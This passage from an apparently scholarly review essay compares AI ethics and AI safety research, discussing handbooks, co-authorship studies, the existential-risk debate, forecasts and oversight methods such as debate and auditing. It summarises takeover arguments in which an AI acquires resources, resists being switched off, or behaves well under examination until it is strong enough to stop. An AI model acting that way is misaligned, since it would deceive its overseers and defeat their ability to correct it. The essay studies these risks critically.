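In the other passage, on alignment, Bryson says she thinks the idea of "value-aligned" autonomous AI is probably "misguided". In her view, a system that nobody can hold accountable cannot be a moral agent, and building values into it does not make it one. She wants machines to express the changing intentions of their human operators transparently enough for others to hold the operators responsible. She also fears that technology that enforces values would invite abuse, because even if its first controller were benign, a worse one could take it over.

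The fear of abuse is well founded, and AI safety researchers have no easy answer to it. But under the definition used here, making a machine reliably do what its operator intends is a form of alignment, so Bryson rejects less of alignment than she appears to. Her alternative still needs a way to convey intentions correctly to a very capable system.

### Other books of the period

The same publisher released Matthew Liao's *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* in October 2020, fifteen weeks after the handbook. It has seventeen essays in four parts, and one part covers the long-term impact of superintelligence. Reviewing the book some years later in *Social and Political Aspects of the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher John Symons reports that Bostrom, Allan Dafoe and Carrick Flynn take the arrival of superintelligent AI as the starting point for an essay on policy. They discuss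 how governments should treat artificial beings, whether such beings should have political representation and who should control their replication.

Liao's book also includes a criticism of alignment by Shannon Vallor and Wendell Wallach, who argue that observing people shows what they prefer, but not what is right or just. This is a serious problem for the method Kuipers mentions, since the preferences a robot learns may be prejudiced.

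Liao's volume has the opposite gap to the handbook's. Symons finds no papers on privacy, bias, opacity, trust, fairness or explainability in the part about the near future, and calls this the book's most serious weakness. He explains that the field has since turned to immediate harms, partly because people have seen social media and mobile phones change politics and private life, which made speculation about a distant singularity seem less urgent. Large language models later raised pressing questions about education, expertise and companionship. Symons still thinks it prudent to consider existential risk. He suggests treating the singularity as a philosophical fable, useful in the way that the "state of nature" was to early modern political thinkers.

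His account is plausible for the field as a whole but doesn't explain why these two books differ. Much of Liao's material came from a conference in 2016, and Dubber's project began only a year later. The editors' interests and their choice of whom to invite probably mattered more than the date.

Later handbooks cover both kinds of concern. *The Cambridge Handbook of Responsible Artificial Intelligence* (2022) has a chapter by Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who funds work on existential risk, and the AI safety researcher Richard Ngo. Carissa Véliz's *Oxford Handbook of Digital Ethics* has one chapter on value alignment and another on existential risk.

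### The long-term case in the digital ethics handbook

The chapter on existential risk is the clearest example of what the Dubber volume lacks. Vold and Harris (2021), in *How Does Artificial Intelligence Pose an Existential Risk?*, examine three reasons for concern, which are the control problem, a race to develop AI and the use of AI as a weapon. They spend most of their time on the control problem, because it is peculiar to AI. Their version of the argument goes roughly like this:

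1. It is possible to build an AI system with a decisive strategic advantage over all other forms of intelligence.
2. People might be unable to control such a system.
3. A system's intelligence does not determine its goals, so this system could have goals that conflict with human values.
4. AI systems are likely to adopt certain intermediate goals, such as acquiring resources, whatever their final goals are, and some of these are bad for people.
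5. It is therefore possible to build AI systems that threaten humanity's existence.

Bostrom calls the claim that intelligence and goals are independent the orthogonality thesis, and the claim about intermediate goals the instrumental convergence thesis. Korinek retells the paperclip story but refers readers to Bostrom for a full treatment. The handbook's index has no entry for either thesis.

Critics have attacked several of these steps. The original route to a decisive advantage was an intelligence explosion, in which each AI system designs a better one. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio has suggested that every form of intelligence may run into a "wall of complexity". Improvements might also bring diminishing returns, or the system might run short of resources. Thorstad argues that the hypothesis rests on implausible assumptions about growth. Vold and Harris conclude that an explosion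 is neither inevitable nor impossible. They add that enormous damage may not require one, because a narrower system could cause it if it controlled financial markets or military decisions.

The writer Michael Chorost objects that a machine clever enough to cover the Earth with solar panels would know that this was wrong. Vold and Harris answer that the intelligence in question is skill at prediction and planning. They also cite David Hume's point that nobody can derive what ought to be from facts alone. A machine might also know what is right without caring about it, as people sometimes do.

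The argument also does not depend on a machine being malicious or wanting to rule anyone, which partly answers Bryson's point about dominance. Vold and Harris borrow an example from Stuart Russell in which somebody asks a machine to reverse ocean acidification. The machine finds a catalyst that works, but the reaction uses up a quarter of the oxygen in the atmosphere.

Vold and Harris see three obstacles to an obvious solution, which is to give the machine the right values. First, people disagree about values. Second, people state their wishes badly, like King Midas, who asked for everything he touched to turn to gold and didn't exclude his food. In a textbook example, a cleaning robot that scores points for collecting dirt dumps the dirt so it can collect it again. Third, human values are flawed, and a machine that fixed today's values in place could prevent moral progress.

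Vold and Harris have strong reservations about all this. They call the control problem a very low-probability risk, and say the usual scenarios are so odd that readers are tempted to dismiss them as science fiction. They also doubt whether today's misbehaving programs are evidence about far more advanced ones. They conclude only that a dangerous system is possible, which is little help to a government deciding how much to spend on preventing one. But they give no calculation for their low estimate, and they say at the outset that they do not aim to assign probabilities.

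They also think AI is more likely to cause extinction indirectly, for instance by destroying habitats, than by killing everyone outright. They suggest that deliberate killing would seem to require something like consciousness. This fits poorly with their account of instrumental goals, since a system without consciousness could still kill people who might switch it off.

Their reasons for worrying about the race to develop AI are close to Korinek's but more specific. A leading team might need to pause while it invents a control mechanism, or to accept one that makes its system slower. With a large lead it could do either and stay ahead, but in a close race it would probably fall behind. AI could also weaken nuclear deterrence, which depends on each side being able to strike back after an attack. If a country believed an enemy's AI could find its hidden submarines, it might strike first in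 a crisis, even if the enemy had no such system.

Vold and Harris are least persuaded that weapons are a distinct existential risk. Autonomous weapons could make wars easier to start, and criminals or terrorists could misuse AI, but in most of these cases AI would be one of several causes, and other technologies pose similar dangers. The index of *The Oxford Handbook of Ethics of AI* lists a discussion of a ban on weaponised AI in the chapter on military ethics. The first page of that chapter is also the only page the index lists for Tallinn.

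## Where AI ethics and AI safety disagree, and where the handbook stands

The handbook has many chapters on present harms and only a few pages on loss of control. In the wider research literature, too, most people work on one subject or the other. Two recent studies measured how far apart the two groups are.

### How separate the communities are

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, studied who writes papers with whom. They started with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, and used keywords and a language model to pick out 6,442 on AI ethics or AI safety. They classed a paper as mixed if it had keywords from both the ethics and safety lists, and fewer than one in ten did. They labelled authors the same way and mapped co-authorships among the 4,564 who had at least two papers in the set.

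The study found that 83.1% of collaborations joined two people from the same side. Given the number of specialists on each side, random pairing would produce about half, so the separation is real. But 51% of the authors in the network had used keywords from both fields, and the published percentages are exactly consistent with each other if the calculation excludes these people. The 83.1% figure therefore probably describes only the specialists, who make up a little less than half of the network.

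Roytburg and Miller also argue that the link between the fields is fragile, because the best-connected 5% of authors lie on 88.1% of the shortest chains of co-authors from one field to the other. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the figure was still 86.4% when they shuffled the labels at random. It mostly reflects a few people writing a great many papers.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, studied what papers say about the other field. They collected 1,775 papers from the two main AI ethics conferences and 1,780 on AI safety, and had a language model score how far each one engaged with the other field and combined its ideas with their own. The scores put each paper in one of four groups:

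| Group | What its papers do | Ethics papers | Safety papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disengagement | Leave the other field's positions alone | 96.0% | 94.8% |
| Compartmentalised coexistence | Include both sets of concerns without debating them | 1.4% | 2.7% |
| Critical bridging | Discuss the differences and look for joint work | 1.2% | 2.1% |
| Radical confrontation | Reject the other field's approach | 1.5% | 0.3% |

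Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe disengagement as a deliberate refusal, but their scoring also counts papers that have no reason to mention the other field. A paper on fairer face recognition, for example, need not discuss superintelligence. The differences between the three small groups also call for some caution, because the groups contain only 163 papers in total and the researchers' scores agreed only moderately with the model's until they read the model's reasons and revised some of their own scores.

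Both fields nevertheless study opaque models, unreliable benchmarks, malicious use, weak governance and systems that fail when conditions change. They overlap most directly on alignment. About 30% of the bridging papers deal with moral reasoning and about 25% with reward modelling, or training a system on a learned estimate of what people prefer. Each subject appears in only about 10% of the disengaged papers. But the confrontational papers also cover these subjects, and often discuss whether anyone can combine conflicting values into a single target for a machine.

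Under this scheme, most of the handbook's chapters would presumably count as disengaged. Bryson's footnote on Bostrom is closer to confrontation. Korinek comes closest to bridging, because he analyses extinction with the same economic ideas he applies to more ordinary harms.

### Whether existential risk crowds out present harms

In 2023 the editors of *Nature* urged people to stop talking about a future AI doomsday. "Fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive", they wrote, a claim that *Big bang, low bar* quotes and disputes. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) summarises the editors' reasons. They argued that talk of an all-powerful technology encourages countries to race for it, which attracts investment and weakens calls for regulation, and that it lets a small group of executives and technologists dominate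 the discussion. Critics who argue that existential risk distracts from present harms add that those with the least power often lose out, because they must wait for justice while others prepare for a speculative danger.

Gebru later went further in *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024), written with the philosopher Émile Torres. They argue that much of the drive to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) has its moral roots in twentieth-century Anglo-American eugenics. Torres coined TESCREAL as an acronym for seven overlapping movements, including transhumanism, effective altruism and longtermism (the view that our effects on the far future matter enormously). Gebru and Torres also argue that the eugenicists' prejudices are still widespread in the movement to build AGI, and that this movement uses the language of safety to evade accountability.

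On this account, the AI safety community is partly responsible for the harm, a more serious charge than distraction. Gebru and Torres want researchers to build systems with defined tasks, for which someone can write safety protocols. A reader could agree with this recommendation without accepting their account of the history, since a system with a defined task is easier to test whatever its builders believe.

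The mathematician Olle Häggström, who places himself mainly on the safety side, replies in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety* (2024) that the two fields don't necessarily compete for a fixed amount of attention. He suggests that publicity for one could make people care more about AI's effects in general, and so help the other. He also finds that calls for the other side to be quiet come overwhelmingly from AI ethicists. Some of them suggest that people raise safety concerns to distract from the real issues, and one of his examples is a 2023 post by Bryson.

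Häggström accuses Gebru and Torres of cutting a quotation misleadingly. They quoted the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton calling machines that outthink people a more serious threat than bias, but left out his next words, in which he said that bias needs urgent attention. Häggström concedes that Torres has some evidence for linking safety advocates with people who want faster AI development. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all signed a statement about extinction risk and then kept racing to develop AI. Häggström is less convincing when he suggests that left-wing politics makes the danger hard for some ethicists to accept. He calls this speculation, and a critic could just as easily speculate about why mathematicians like the idea of superintelligence.

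His most useful point is that the dispute depends on whether the risk is real. Meredith Whittaker, a prominent critic of the AI industry, calls it a "ghost story". If she is right, money spent on reducing it is wasted, even if none of that money would have gone to AI ethics. But if the risk is real, diverting some attention to it may be justified.

Swoboda and colleagues break the argument into four supposed effects of talking about extinction: more hype and investment, dominance by technology executives, corporate talk that dwells on the future, and laws that do the same. For each, they ask whether it happens, whether talk of extinction causes it, and whether it would distract anyone. Funding for generative AI did rise nearly eightfold to $25.2 billion, for example, but they think ChatGPT explains both the investment and the worry about extinction. They also point out that California's governor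 signed several bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risk. One member of the team works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on existential risk.

This shows the distraction argument needs more evidence than its supporters usually give. It doesn't refute the argument, because nobody knows how many bills on present harms California would have passed if legislators had never heard of extinction risk. Swoboda and colleagues also accept that there may be some trade-offs. Cleaning bias and toxic material out of training data could be a priority for someone worried about present harms but do little to reduce the risk of extinction.

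The best experimental test is Hoes and Gilardi (2025), *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people, 1,500 in Britain and the rest in the United States. Participants read five news items about AI's existential risks, its immediate risks or its benefits, while a control group read nothing. Everyone then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, or how likely and how serious those outcomes were.

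Items about existential risk raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. They did not reduce the ratings for immediate harms, which rose by 0.18 points in the first experiment, though the evidence for an increase was weaker in the third. The only sign that existential risk distracted people from immediate harms was in the second experiment, where they rated the impact of those harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. That result was just short of statistical significance after correction for multiple tests, and the third experiment, with 4,800 people, did not reproduce it. In every group, people thought AI more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones.

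This is good evidence against the idea that a few frightening headlines make people forget about bias, but much weaker evidence about funding or policy. A participant can rate both kinds of risk highly, while a foundation with a fixed budget or a parliamentary committee with limited time has to choose. The experiments also measured opinions right after people read a few short texts, and years of news coverage may work differently. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) likewise treats institutional agenda-setting, funding and regulatory attention as open questions. A better test would compare the grants of funders that support both fields, or the agendas of legislators, before and after the 2023 surge in publicity.

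Space in a book is also limited, and in the handbook present harms evidently did the crowding out.

### How near superintelligence is

The handbook's proportions would matter less if superintelligence were impossible or a century away. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for its "AI 2027" scenario, now thinks superintelligence could be very close. In the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for a milestone called the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. This is the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering.

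The group then shortened its forecasts sharply in its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026). The update gives a unanimous forecast that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. It gives a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. The main evidence is an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one laboratory. This evidence is relevant because the forecast depends on AI improving AI, but it is narrow support for such a large claim.

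In the same month, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) set out a different view in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They chart opinions by how seriously a person takes AI's power to transform society and how seriously that person takes the bottlenecks that slow its effects. They score high on both. They think the speed of human and organisational change will limit the pace of AI's effects more than AI's capabilities will, and they reject the idea that superintelligence would simply remove such obstacles. Alignment is only one of the defences they recommend. They think the most neglected is resilience, society's capacity to withstand harm and recover from it.

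These positions conflict less than they appear to, because the AI Futures Project forecasts what machines will be able to do, while Kapoor and colleagues focus mainly on what happens afterwards. For example, an AI system could outperform every radiologist in 2028, and hospitals could still take ten years to change how they work.

The disagreement is sharper over loss of control. Bottlenecks slow uses of AI that need people's cooperation, such as a hospital buying software. They would give less protection against a system that acted without permission, although such a system would still need computers, electricity and perhaps human help. Bottlenecks may also slow AI research if experiments take time or chips are scarce. Kapoor and colleagues take the automation of AI research seriously but do not assume that it will lead to superintelligence.

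A small allocation was easier to defend when the handbook was being written. Häggström notes that as late as 2020 and 2021 people usually measured the time to transformative AI in decades, and that the most ambitious forecast of the period had a median about thirty years away. He now objects to calling these risks "long-term" because many experts expect the decisive advances within a few years.

This does not make the chapters on hiring, policing and migration less accurate, but the book's balance of topics has dated badly. Even Kapoor and colleagues, who expect slow social change, call advanced AI transformative and want evidence on whether it will start to improve itself. A reader who knew the subject only from Bryson's sceptical chapter would be poorly prepared for either position. Korinek thought it was prudent to think about superintelligence before anyone could be sure of it, and that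 view has held up much better.

The handbook has something to offer on resilience. Kapoor and colleagues want serious reform of institutions, and much of the handbook is about what institutions would need to govern AI.

### Whether the two agendas need different remedies

Roytburg and Miller pair accountability in AI ethics with scalable oversight in AI safety because both are about reliable human supervision, and transparency with interpretability because both are about opaque models. The pairs are helpful, but the two tasks in each are rather different.

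Kroll argues that accountability needs a record and someone with the authority to judge it. A reviewer who opens a lender's files can usually tell whether the program followed the lender's rules. Scalable oversight is for cases where the reviewer can't tell, because the system knows more than its supervisor. *What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) describes one technique, called debate. A person asks an AI system a question too hard for them to answer, and a second system, often a copy of the first, repeatedly challenges its answer. The person then decides whether the answer withstood the challenges. This works only if a false answer is harder to defend than a true one.

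Researchers can test such methods by "sandwiching", which means choosing tasks where the system is more capable than its supervisor but less capable than an expert. For example, someone with no medical training might use debate to supervise a system's answers about medicine, and doctors would then check the results. Success would be encouraging, but it wouldn't prove that the method works on questions no expert can answer.

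Transparency and interpretability differ in who needs the explanation. A rejected borrower might want to know that an extra $5,000 of income would have changed the decision. The borrower can act on that explanation or challenge it, but learns almost nothing from it about how the model works. Mechanistic interpretability aims to explain the model's internal computations well enough to predict its behaviour, including behaviour not seen in tests. The same methods could serve both purposes. For example, an auditor could use them to search a lending model for a hidden proxy for race.

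Sometimes a single remedy deals with both kinds of harm. Harding and Kirk-Giannini point out that language models can produce both hate speech and bomb instructions because both were in the training text. But a remedy for one harm can also cause another. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh cite evidence that methods for making language models less toxic have biased them against marginalised groups. Researchers have to study both toxicity and bias to notice this.

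The plan for external auditors at the largest AI developers is a current test of how far accountability can go. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, so the companies may hire auditors before the standards they are to apply are ready. The law firm Arnold & Porter, in *What's In A Name?* (November 2026), describes the agreement behind these deadlines as a set of voluntary commitments.

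Having outsiders check powerful organisations fits the handbook well. An auditor could find out whether a company ran the safety tests it promised, whether it kept proper logs and who approved a release despite a warning. But Yeung and colleagues would probably see the same weakness in these audits as in voluntary codes, since companies hire the auditors and an auditor without legal powers can't stop a release.

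Even a fully independent auditor would leave most of the alignment problem unsolved. Financial auditors compare accounts with settled standards, but there is no accepted test for what goals an advanced AI system has. Good behaviour under examination is weak evidence, because a capable system with the wrong goals would have a reason to behave well until it was strong enough to stop. Auditors would therefore need the interpretability and oversight methods that safety researchers are still trying to develop. Until those exist, auditors can confirm that a company followed its procedures but can't establish whether the resulting system is aligned.

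Public oversight is still worth having, because a careless company could cause a disaster with methods that would have been adequate if used carefully. AI ethicists also have long experience with auditing, but they seldom apply it to preventing such disasters. Public oversight comes up in only one of the 21 bridging papers that Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found in AI ethics, compared with 13 of the 38 from AI safety.

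### Proposals for a single field

Harding and Kirk-Giannini want to end the division between AI ethics and AI safety. They define AI safety as all research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems, so it includes research on biased hiring software as well as research on superintelligence. They want researchers on both subjects to share conferences, and AI companies to stop keeping separate "ethics" and "safety" teams. Projects would then compete on how much harm they are likely to prevent.

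This proposal is sensible, but it would move the dispute over priorities into the new field without settling it. Harding and Kirk-Giannini suspect that work on catastrophes would not deserve priority over other work. Many safety researchers would say it does, and the two sides would still have to compare a measured error rate with a disputed probability of extinction.

Their definition also leaves out some of what the handbook does best. They say that proposals for accountability aim mainly at justice for people whom AI has harmed, and that questions of power and legitimacy are hard to describe in terms of harm reduction. This seems a little too strict about accountability, since a company that expects to be held responsible for a disaster has a reason to prevent one. But they are right that reducing harm is not the only concern. The objection to jailing people because of a forecast, for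 example, is not only about harm.

AlgorithmWatch's position is harder to classify. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) accept that near-term accountability and long-term safety research could inform each other, but they call the two perspectives "structurally at odds" as long as longtermists rely on expected-value calculations about future lives. If a trillion future lives depend on humanity's survival, reducing the chance of extinction by one in a million is worth a million lives in expectation. Hardly any present injustice could outweigh that, and the calculation leaves out rights such as dignity and autonomy.

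This is a strong objection to the calculation, but concern about extinction doesn't depend on the trillion. Häggström still accepts the longtermist argument, but he now prefers to stress that AI might kill people alive today. A 1% chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 80 million expected deaths, without counting anyone unborn. The 1% is still a guess, as Loi and colleagues would point out, but a government that ignores the question is also acting on a guess.

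Loi and colleagues also describe how present harms could lead to catastrophe. Human rights violations could weaken democracy, and weakened democracies might fail to cooperate against an existential threat. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) similarly argues that the harms of existing systems could worsen other existential risks, but it leaves estimating the likelihood to later research. If these arguments are right, the handbook's chapters on surveillance and unaccountable decisions are relevant to existential risk even where they don't mention it.
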